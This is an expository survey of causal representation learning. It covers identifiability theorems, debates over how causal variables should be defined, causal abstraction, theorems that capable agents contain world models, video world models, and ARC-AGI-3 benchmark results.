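*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) derives 30 of these results from a single theorem about a group of latent variables with some property that stays the same across several data sets. With two camera views, that property is the variables' exact values. With separate environments, it may be their distribution, and with time series, it is their distribution given the previous moment.

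The theorem requires that the property fail whenever a variable from outside the group enters the mixture, and that the encoder keep all the information about the group. The analyst can then recover the group as a whole, separate from all other variables. Overlapping groups can isolate single variables. If one comparison leaves z₁ and z₃ unchanged and another leaves z₁ and z₂ unchanged, the two groups share only z₁. Variables outside every group generally remain unidentified, although the analyst can sometimes recover them if they are independent of the group.

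The change between data sets does not have to be a causal intervention for this to work. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃. They replaced z₂ with fresh random values but calculated z₃ from the old ones. No experiment on the chain could produce such data. Their encoder still recovered most of the information about z₁ and z₃, and almost none about z₂, because the distribution of z₁ and z₃ had stayed the same.

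Recovering a variable is therefore weak evidence that it is causal, because it may only be a quantity whose distribution remained stable across the data sets. So Yao and colleagues separate recovering the variables from recovering the graph, which does usually need causal assumptions.

### Environments in which several mechanisms change

Single-variable interventions are rare outside the laboratory. Two hospitals, for example, may differ in their patients, doctors and equipment at once. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for a more realistic theory: interventions may be imperfect, they may affect several variables at once, and the analyst need not know which variables they affect or which environments have interventions on the same variables.

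They prove that environments of this kind can still determine the whole graph under any smooth, invertible mixing function, if each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The proof relies on a difference in curvature between causes and effects. If z₂ := z₁² + U₂ and both noise terms have variance 1, the log density of the latent variables is, apart from a constant,

−½z₁² − ½(z₂ − z₁²)²

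The second derivative of the log density with respect to z₂ is −1 everywhere. With respect to z₁ it is −1 + 2z₂ − 6z₁², which varies with z₁ and z₂. The second derivative is always constant for a variable with no effects, so the analyst can use it to find the end of the graph and work backwards.

For this to work with an unknown mixing function, the environments must differ in many independent ways. For two variables with an arrow between them, the theorem requires at least eight environments, and the number grows with the size of the graph.

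The recovered variables are also less precise. Each may still be mixed with some of its direct causes, specifically those that also directly cause all of its direct effects. In a graph with only z₁ → z₂, the analyst recovers z₁ unmixed but may recover something like z₂ + 3z₁ instead of z₂. A perfect intervention on z₂ would have ruled this out.

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) achieves the same level of precision in the linear case using only as many environments as there are latent variables. The noise must be non-Gaussian, but its distribution may differ between environments, as it might if laboratories used different instruments. Each variable's equation must also vary enough between environments. For example, a variable with three causes needs at least four settings of its equation, none of which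 is a weighted sum of the others.

Changing several variables at once can be an advantage. The 2023 paper *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* considers interventions that hold several variables at fixed values. A variable held fixed has no variance, and the method uses this to identify it.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show how few such environments a linear model needs. For every two latent variables, some environment must change the first but not the second, and another must change the second but not the first. Four environments can do this for six variables:

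| Environment | Variables held fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 |

Thirteen environments are enough for 1,000 variables, whereas intervening on one variable at a time would take 1,000 environments in the worst case. The analyst does not need to know which variables each environment holds fixed. The theorem also requires data from before the interventions, recorded at two noise levels, and the noise variance of each variable must change by a different ratio between the two.

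Lee and colleagues also prove limits on the error when the number of recordings is finite, whereas most earlier theorems assume unlimited data. They know of only one other paper with such limits, which covers single-variable interventions. In that paper, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

A small change in a mechanism may also be undetectable in a finite sample. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis to assume that each mechanism either stays the same or changes by a detectable amount. They apply their method to survey answers, treating countries as environments even though the differences between them don't come from interventions, and they allow several mechanisms to differ. The method returns a range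 of plausible models with probabilities, because data from a limited number of countries and answers may not be enough to identify a single model.

### Do the interventions presuppose the variables?

An experimenter who can change one variable at a time seems to already know what the variables are. If so, the theorems would assume what the analyst set out to find.

One reply is that the experimenter does not have to know which variable each intervention changes. Squires and colleagues give the example of treating cells with many small molecules, each of which might disrupt one mechanism inside the cell. Most molecules are probably less selective, but a laboratory could try to keep only the selective ones. In the linear case, it can partly check selectivity from the recordings, because a change to one mechanism alters the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2, while a change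 to two mechanisms can produce a higher rank. Squires and colleagues developed a statistical test based on this.

This reply is weaker for the theorems that need two interventions per variable. Ng and colleagues prove that, with single-variable interventions, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the names of the variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that researchers can get this knowledge by running the same experimental set-up with different settings. They can do so without understanding what the settings control.

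But what counts as a single variable depends on how one describes the system. Let the red and green brightness in the tunnel, R and G, be independent Gaussians with variance 1, measured from their usual levels. In one environment, someone raises both means by 1. In another, they raise the mean of R by 1 and lower the mean of G by 1. Each environment changes both R and G, but the first changes only the sum R + G, and the second only the difference R − G. The sum and the difference are also independent, so they meet every requirement of a model with single-variable interventions.

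An algorithm that assumes such interventions will therefore return the sum and the difference, and no test on the photographs can show that R and G were the intended variables. Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. Someone whose only controls were a master dimmer and a colour-balance dial would naturally use the sum and difference as variables, and those who think the right variables depend on the available actions would expect this result.

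The theorems for multi-variable interventions make a weaker assumption. Lee and colleagues require only that, for every pair of variables, some environment changes the first without the second and another changes the second without the first, so no environment has to change just one variable. In the example, the red and green lights fail this condition because they change together in both environments. A third environment that changed only the red light would rule out the sum and difference as variables that change one at a time, but the condition would also require an environment in which the green light changed and the red did not.

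The condition still refers to the true variables, so an analyst who has only photographs cannot confirm that the experimenter met it. Outside information can help. For example, a few photographs with known red and green settings would be enough to show that an encoder was returning their sum and difference.

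## The view that the right variables depend on the actions and the question

An encoder that returns the sum and difference of the red and green light in the tunnel is wrong only if red and green are the variables it should have found. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that the data has one correct set of variables. In their view, a good set predicts how certain actions affect certain outcomes, so people who can take different actions, or who care about different outcomes, may be right to use different variables.

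### Two particles described in two ways

Spirtes (2009), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives an example with two particles on a line. Their positions P₁ and P₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and each particle stays put until someone moves it. Now define

C = 2P₁ + P₂
D = P₁ + 2P₂

This loses no information, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. But changing one variable means something different in each description.

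| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Move particle 1 to 0, leave particle 2 alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, hold D fixed | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both C and D, and changing C alone moves both particles. The algebra does not favour either description.

C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other and no third quantity causes both, because C and D are only another way of describing the positions. Reichenbach's principle that every dependence has a causal explanation therefore fails for them.

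Redefining variables can also complicate a graph. Suppose A causes B through A := U₁ and B := 3A + U₂, where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Let C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Once the system has settled, Spirtes's method of translation gives

C := D − U_C
D := (4/3)C + (1/3)U_D

where U_C = 2U₁ + U₂ and U_D = U₁ + 2U₂ have a correlation of 0.8. A single arrow has become a loop with dependent noise. In 2009 Spirtes knew of no search algorithm with a proof of reliability for graphs that have both features. That is a practical reason to prefer A and B, even for someone who doesn't think they are any more real than C and D.

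The meaning of an intervention can also depend on which other variables are on the list. In a case adapted from another of Spirtes's examples, a lamp is wired to switch 1 but not to switch 2, and M records whether the two switches are in the same position. If the list contains M and switch 1, changing M while holding switch 1 fixed means flipping switch 2, which doesn't affect the lamp. If the list contains M and switch 2, changing M while holding switch 2 fixed means flipping switch 1, which changes the lamp. So whether M affects the lamp depends on which switch is on the list with it. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* asks when a variable is suitable as a cause relative to a set of variables.

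Philosophers who define causes through interventions have suggested several criteria for choosing between equivalent lists of variables. They favor variables that can each change without the others, relations that hold under many conditions, and graphs with few arrows. They also favor variables that people can measure and control. The pressure of a gas, for example, is stable for long enough that people can work with it, unlike most quantities one could calculate from the positions of its molecules. These criteria depend on the purpose of the inquiry, but they do not make causal claims a matter of taste, because once someone has decided to predict the effects of interventions, the system determines which variables predict them well.

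### Grouping images by their effects

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) construct a variable from pixels by starting with an outcome. They group images by how each would affect that outcome if someone made the image deliberately.

In the main example, two hidden conditions, H₁ and H₂, are each on half the time, independently. H₁ puts a vertical bar somewhere in the image, and H₂ puts in a horizontal bar. Whether an observer responds depends on whether the image contains a horizontal bar and also directly on H₁, which might be a sound the observer hears. Suppose the observer responds 10% of the time when H₁ is off and there is no horizontal bar, and that H₁ adds 50 percentage points and a horizontal bar adds 30.

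| Bars in the image | Response rate in passive data | Response rate if someone makes the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% |
| Horizontal only | 40% | 65% |
| Vertical only | 60% | 35% |
| Both | 90% | 65% |

Drawing an image does not affect H₁, which is still on half the time. An image drawn without a horizontal bar therefore gets a response rate of 35%, the average of 10% and 60%. The vertical bar is the better predictor of the response in passive data, but drawing one does not change the response rate.

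Grouping the images by their passive rates gives four observational classes, while grouping them by the rates for deliberately made images gives two causal classes. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause as the variable that gives an image's causal class. In this example, the visual cause is the presence of a horizontal bar, and defining it didn't require anyone to think of bars beforehand.

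Researchers cannot find the causal classes by testing every image, because even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible versions. The causal coarsening theorem reduces the number of tests needed. It applies when the image comes before the response and contains no record of it, and it allows for hidden conditions that affect both. In almost all such models with the same observational classes, two images in the same observational class also belong to the same causal class. Researchers can therefore test one image from each observational class and apply the result to the rest of that class. The example needs four experiments, each of which shows one image many times. A neural network can then learn from the resulting labels to classify new images.

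"Almost all" excludes exact coincidences. If H₁ and the horizontal bar each added 40 points, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a passive response rate of 50%. They would share an observational class, even though making the images would produce rates of 30% and 70%. Exact ties are unlikely, but rates of 49% and 51% are hard to tell apart in a limited sample. Most real images occur only once, so researchers must estimate the passive rates with a model that generalises from similar images.

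Chalupka and colleagues tested the approach on simulated images with bars. They trained a network to switch the cause on or off while changing as few pixels as possible. Its early attempts failed almost 40% of the time. After they had tested the altered images and retrained the network 20 times, about 6% of its attempts failed, and it had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones.

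They also trained ten separate networks on handwritten digits to make people see, or stop seeing, a particular digit. Images of a 1 and a 4 belong to the same causal class if the outcome is whether people see a 7, but to different classes if the outcome is whether they see a 4, and each grouping is correct for its own question.

All of these questions treat the image as the cause, so the method would not find the lamp in photographs of the tunnel.

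### Coarse models that predict interventions

Causal abstraction extends the idea from one variable to a whole model. It relates a detailed structural causal model to a coarser one, which may have fewer variables or fewer values per variable. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives two standard definitions, one from Rubenstein et al. (2017) and a stricter one from Beckers and Halpern (2019).

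Both definitions use two translations. A state map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse model, and an intervention map ω turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(detailed model's distribution under i) = coarse model's distribution under ω(i).

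An analyst must get the same distribution whether they intervene on the detailed model and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then intervene on the coarse model. The map from detailed to coarse interventions must also preserve order, so that adding settings to a detailed intervention never removes any from its coarse counterpart.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* has an example with three insurance plans.

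| Plan | Price | Claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 90% |
| B | Low | 10% |
| C | High | 90% |

A coarse variable that groups plans A and C as "reliable" is consistent because giving a customer either plan leads to a 90% approval rate, so do(reliable) has a single effect. Grouping A with B as "cheap" is not consistent, because do(cheap) would lead to 90% approval with plan A and 10% with plan B. This grouping violates what the paper calls the abstract invariance condition, which allows two detailed values to share a coarse value only if they have the same effects on the rest of the coarse model.

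A different question can change which variable is consistent. Suppose plans A and B cost the same, and the outcome is the money customers have left after paying for their plan. Then "cheap" is consistent, but "reliable" is not. The available actions matter too. If a regulator banned plan B, "cheap" could only mean plan A, and do(cheap) would have a single approval rate.

Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter definition, the uniform transformation, because a detailed model and a coarse one can match by accident. A uniform transformation must hold for every distribution of the noise in the detailed model. Suppose one plan approves only small claims and another approves only large ones. If half of all claims are small, both plans approve 50%, and a coarse model that merges the two plans is an exact transformation. If the share of small claims rises to 80%, the plans approve 80% and 20%,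 so the merger is not a uniform transformation.

### What a coarse description loses

Encoders are usually trained without regard to the abstract invariance condition, so the variables they produce may often be more like "cheap" than "reliable". *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* shows how to keep using such a variable. It redefines do(cheap) as a random choice among the cheap plans, weighted by how many each company sells.

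Suppose 80% of the cheap plans that company 1 sells are plan A, and 80% of those that company 2 sells are plan B. Approval rates under do(cheap) are then

Company 1: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%
Company 2: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

If each company has half the customers, the overall rate is 50%.

This repair changes the graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model also needs a direct arrow from the company to approval, because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan a customer has. If a coarsened variable has two separate effects, the lost detail can act as a hidden common cause of both. The paper gives rules for adding these connections and proves that the resulting graph supports correct causal inferences.

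An experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits shows why the extra arrow matters. The digit influenced the image, the image influenced a label for its colour, and the coarse variable recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A model without the extra arrow did not learn the correct effect, however much data it had. Adding the arrow produced a model that improved as the sample grew and had a lower error than a model trained on the full images.

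However, the 74% figure depends on the mix of plans company 1 sells. If the company started selling plans A and B in equal numbers, it would fall to 50%, even though neither plan had changed how it handles claims. An analyst who could see only "cheap" and "expensive" would record a change in how company 1 approves claims.

In the bar images and the insurance example, somebody chose the outcome. Saulus and colleagues try to find a coarse model without choosing an outcome or proposing coarse variables. They assume that the detailed variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. For instance, if each of three genes affects each of three others, the graph has nine arrows. If this influence all passes through one factor, the graph needs only six arrows, three into the factor and three out of it.

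Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over factors is a uniform transformation of the detailed model when each factor is an exact function of the variables that feed into it. To identify the factors, they also require anchors, which loosely means that every factor has some detailed variable that influences it and no other factor, and some detailed variable that it influences and no other factor does. Nobody has to know in advance which variables these are.

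The method needs detailed variables that affect one another, such as genes or neurons. The pixels of a photograph do not affect one another, so the method can simplify a given list of causal variables but cannot derive one from raw pixels.

### Which actions count as interventions

All of these definitions assume that someone can say which intervention a real action carries out. This is often unclear for learned variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that some reasonable-sounding ways of deciding this make causal models impossible to refute.

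They begin with a dialogue about two quantities, A and B, that have the same joint Gaussian distribution as the pair used earlier to show that passive data can fit either causal direction. Omar has measured them and wants to know which causes which. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

Omar tries something, but B still varies, so Sofia tells him he did not carry out the intervention. He tries something else, and now B is always 5 but A is always 1, so she objects that he has also intervened on A. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its old distribution, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

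But she accepted an action as the intervention only when its result matched her prediction, so she could explain away any result. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same. That person would have expected A to have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5 once B was set to 5, and could dismiss the third attempt by saying that Omar must have intervened on A too.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore separate actions, which people take in the world, from interventions, which replace mechanisms in a model. An interpretation is a rule stating which interventions, if any, each action carries out. A model is valid under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the result of every action that the rule matches to an intervention. They consider four requirements for such a rule:

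- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** If an action creates a dependence that the graph rules out, it does not count as any intervention.

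The impossibility result is that only Sofia's rule meets all four, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Under her rule, an action counts as an intervention exactly when the model predicts its result correctly. Every model that fits the passive data is therefore valid, and no experiment can refute it.

The reasoning is short. Suppose a rule meets all four requirements and counts some action as intervention d.

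1. By D4, the result of the action fits the graph. Some intervention b, which may replace every mechanism in the model, therefore predicts that result exactly.
2. By D3, adding b to the interventions under consideration does not change whether the action counts as d.
3. By D1, the action also counts as b.
4. By D2, b and d must predict the same distribution, so d predicts the result of the action exactly.

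A rule that meets all four requirements can therefore never count an action as an intervention whose prediction fails.

### Rules that allow a model to fail

A rule can avoid the circularity only by violating at least one of the four requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues construct rules that each violate only one, which shows that none of the four follows from the other three.

Under one rule, which drops D1, an action counts as an intervention on a variable only if it makes that variable independent of its causes (a perfect intervention). Every other variable must still depend on its causes, or keep its old distribution if it has none. Suppose someone raises the mean of A by 1, the mean of B also rises by 1, and the two vary together as before. If B causes A, then A still depends on its cause, so the action can count only as an intervention on B that raises its mean by 1. This model predicts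 that the mean of A will rise by 0.5. It rose by 1, which refutes the model, while the model in which A causes B predicts the result correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues use the same rule to refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, without any information about the components of total cholesterol.

Another rule drops D2 and counts an action as an intervention on B if it changes B's mechanism in the way the intervention requires, whatever it does to other variables. This rule also refutes the model in which B causes A in the case above, but it is very strict. Omar's second attempt now counts as setting B to 5, and it refutes both models, because both predict that A will vary, but A was always 1. If people can take actions that change two mechanisms at once, the rule will refute most models.

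A more flexible approach counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. If volunteers in a study of smoking also started a strict exercise programme, most people would say that the study no longer measured the effect of smoking. Jørgensen and colleagues show with a small game that the result depends on what "simplest" means. A player can move to any of six positions, three on the left and three on the right:

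| Position | 1 (left) | 2 (left) | 3 (left) | 4 (right) | 5 (right) | 6 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Steps to reach it | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In passive data, the player chooses positions at random, so going left wins two-thirds of the time and going right wins one-third. A coarse model in which the side causes the reward predicts the same win rates under interventions. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, the player picks one of the three left positions at random, and the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the player always goes to position 2 and always loses. The model is therefore valid only in the first case, even though the passive data are the same in both.

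Ordinary experiments still have value. A trial protocol normally specifies what counts as giving the drug before anyone sees the results, and in the tunnel an experimenter sets the red light by entering a number for it. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that successful science relies on restrictions like these, even when nobody writes them down. The difficulty is greater for a coordinate learned by an encoder, because there is no control for setting it and no protocol specifying what counts as changing it.

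### Consequences for learned representations

The theorems of causal representation learning leave the order and scale of the variables undetermined. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless under the rule that gives up D2, provided that every available action changes only one variable. Reordering or rescaling the variables then gives an equally valid model, so they see no sense in which the original variables are more truly causal. They also question the statement by von Kügelgen and colleagues that an arbitrary scale prevents exact predictions. Someone can define do(coordinate = 3) as an action after which the learned coordinate equals 3, and the model can predict the effect on the other coordinates.

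However, the theorems concern the training environments, while validity concerns every action that someone might take later. Even if each training environment changes only one variable, a later action could change two, and under this rule such an action can refute the learned model. A proof of identifiability is therefore not enough to show that the model will predict the effects of new actions.

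Jørgensen and colleagues propose calling a representation causal if some model over it is valid for a stated set of interventions under a stated interpretation. By this definition, one system can have many causal representations, including trivial ones. For example, an encoder that returns zero for every photograph qualifies because its output never changes. To exclude such cases, researchers would have to add requirements, such as that the representation keep enough information to answer a particular question.

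### Do physical mechanisms single out the variables?

Defenders of a single correct list of variables can reply that there are physical reasons to prefer some descriptions over others. Spirtes makes a version of this argument about the two particles. Each position belongs to its own region of space, whereas C and D each depend on both regions. Changing C while holding D fixed requires moving both particles simultaneously by matching amounts. No reliable mechanism could react to the position of one particle and instantly adjust the other, because the signal would have to travel faster than light.

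Spirtes accepts that this may make the positions the right variables in that example but doubts that the argument extends to most uses of causal inference. Intelligence and personality do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do inflation and national income. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug also rarely know which single variable they are changing, if there is one. One drug might change only LDL cholesterol, while another might change total cholesterol but not the difference between LDL and HDL.

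The statistical evidence for a preferred list is mixed. If the particles' positions were spread evenly over a range instead of being Gaussian, independent component analysis could recover them from C and D without any intervention. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes using independent components to detect badly defined variables. Spirtes points out, though, that in linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, one can always find one set of variables that meets the independence requirement. Finding such a set does not show that real actions change those variables one at a time.

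Unplanned changes would be better evidence of which variables to use. Suppose a team can adjust the tunnel's lamp only with a master dimmer and a colour-balance dial, and so describes the light by the sum and difference of red and green. If the green light starts to fail, each loss of brightness lowers the sum and raises the difference, red minus green, by the same amount. These matching changes are a repeated coincidence in the team's model, but a model with red and green as its variables explains them by a change in one mechanism.

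The view that physical mechanisms determine the variables would gain support if faults, wear and newly invented controls kept turning out to change one entry each in the same list of variables, especially if nobody had used those changes to choose the list. The view that the variables depend on the actions and the question would gain support if two laboratories with different controls studied the same system and each found a list in which each of its own actions changed one entry, but neither list gave a simple account of the other laboratory's actions or of accidental changes. The tunnel would probably support the first view, because its red and green lights are separate parts. Nobody has a comparable list of parts to check against for a document or a recording of brain activity.

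## The view that large trained models need no variables named in advance

Large neural networks already predict text, video and the results of actions in many systems for which nobody has listed the causal variables. Supporters of this view conclude that such a list is unnecessary. They expect a network to learn whatever causal structure its tasks require if it trains on enough varied data, especially if it can also act and observe the results.

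### Why the internal variables might not matter

Suppose a network learns to predict the next photograph of the light tunnel from the current photograph and a command, such as "turn the second filter by 45 degrees". It could store the red and green brightness, their sum and difference, or a thousand numbers that each mix all five settings, and still predict the same photograph. The ambiguities that causal representation learning tries to remove affect only this internal code, so someone who needs only the predictions can ignore them.

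Varied training data can also partly substitute for planned interventions. A network trained on scans from one hospital may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Recognising the scanner helps much less when the training scans come from a thousand hospitals.

However, somebody named some variables in the tunnel example, because the command refers to a filter and an angle. The keys available to a video game agent and the motors of a robot are also specified in advance. The network can learn what an action affects, but its designers have already decided what counts as an action. Even if a network predicts replies to emails well, someone has to define politeness before asking whether it speeds up those replies.

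### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024) give this view some formal support in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. Regret is the difference between the agent's expected score and the best possible one.

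The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a program decides each evening whether to cover the plants in a greenhouse. Covering them gains 3 points if there is frost and loses 1 point if there isn't. If the probability of frost is p, the expected gain is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, so an optimal program covers the plants when p is above 25%. An analyst who wants to know how an open vent affects frost can proceed as follows:

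1. Tell the program that someone will open the vent. It covers the plants.
2. Tell it that someone will open the vent with probability q, and will otherwise run a heater that rules out frost. The expected gain is now q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.
3. Lower q until the program stops covering the plants. If this happens at q = 0.5, then p = 0.5.
4. Repeat the test with the vent closed. The program leaves the plants uncovered, so the alternative this time is a cooler that guarantees frost. If the decision changes at q = 0.83, then p = 0.1.

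Opening the vent therefore raises the probability of frost from 10% to 50%. The vent affects the frost, and because the graph has no loops, the frost does not affect the vent. If a similar test without any change to the vent gives a 30% probability of frost, the vent must be open on half of all nights. We have now worked out the whole model from the program's decisions.

Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind. The exceptions are exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph.

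The theorem assumes that the analyst already knows that the variables are the vent and the frost, and how the score depends on them. It also assumes that the list of variables includes all common causes, and that the agent performs well under changes to every variable that affects the score. The result therefore concerns the relations between variables that someone has listed. It does not show that an agent would describe a greenhouse by its vent and frost if nobody had defined changes in those terms.

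The theorem also does not show that large-scale training produces robust agents. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For instance, no amount of passive data on the Gaussian pair A and B can determine which causes the other. A method would have to determine this to guarantee low regret under all changes to A and B, so no method can offer that guarantee from passive data alone, however large the dataset.

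The proof covers tasks such as classification, in which the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its score. A later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even under Mediation*, addresses tasks in which the decision does change that environment.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that face new goals instead of new conditions. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. It proves that an agent must have learned such a model if it is good at reaching a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

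A hypothetical robot pushes a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. The analyst lets the robot choose one of two goals for its next ten pushes, either to have the door open at most k times or to have it open more than k times. The robot shows its choice by its first action, turning left for "at most" and right for "more than".

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best choice |
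|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |

A competent robot therefore changes its choice when k reaches 7. Any probability between about 65% and 74% would make it switch at the same point, so the analyst knows that the door opens about 70% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

The theorem also covers imperfect agents. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is p, the error in the recovered probability is at most

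√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 7 percentage points. It shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. For example, to open the door in the next step, it only has to know that pushing works better than pulling.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

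This result requires the analyst to already have a finite list of states and the agent to observe the current state fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, which is closer to the situation of an agent with a camera.

The recovered model may also leave out causal relations within a single time step. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and raises the reading of a light meter in the same step. An agent that knows both changes follow from pressing the button can plan perfectly without knowing whether the lamp moves the meter or the meter controls the lamp. The direction matters only if someone interferes with one of them, for example by covering the meter. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed conditions requires more causal knowledge than reaching new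 goals does.

The two theorems show that anyone who knew all of the agent's decisions could calculate its model from them. They do not show that a network stores this model in some recognisable place or uses it when acting.

### Video models that respond to actions

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators among the things the term "world model" can refer to. It also notes that newer systems less clearly separate predicting the world from choosing actions.

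Two systems from 2025 show what such models can do. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. Meta's V-JEPA 2 predicts a learned representation of the next video frames instead of their pixels. After training on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

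Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap describe the third, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned to predict what happens in the game Minecraft from recorded play, then practised inside its own predictions. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the real game. Only a small part of the recorded video needed labels for the players' actions, because the model could learn most of what it knew about the game's appearance and behaviour from unlabelled video and used the labelled part to connect that knowledge to the controls.

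Recorded actions can still mislead a model. Suppose the left door hides a trap in half of all games, and expert players open it only when they know from an off-screen guide that it is safe. Everyone who opens the door in the recordings is safe, so a model trained on these recordings will predict that opening it is always safe. But an agent that opens the door without the guide would meet the trap half the time. The guide is a confounder. More recordings of the same players would not remove its influence, but an agent that tries the door itself would soon discover the trap.

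A model can also predict accurately without the variables a physicist would choose. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' paths accurately, but the researchers found no sign that it had learned Newton's mechanics.

For example, a model can predict a planet's circular orbit indefinitely from a simple rule, without representing mass or force. When each of the planet's coordinates is measured from the star at regular intervals, the last two values determine the next, as they do for the samples of a pure tone. If the star's mass suddenly doubled, the rule would keep predicting the old orbit. This failure is consistent with the 2024 theorem, under which only agents that cope with such changes must have a causal model.

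### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of puzzle games that tests whether a system can discover how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, which combine several rules. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time.

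The input is raw data, since nothing marks which cells form an object. People could solve every game, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. The March and July figures in the table come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

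| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, which provide unusually direct evidence about its variables. In one game, GPT-6 Astra recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, direction and whether they were carrying anything. In another, it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the rotation of a hub. Nobody had told it that the games contained a player, a hub or lengths. When ARC Prize let the model write and run code in a maze game, it built a program for navigation, then added combat and moving guards. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

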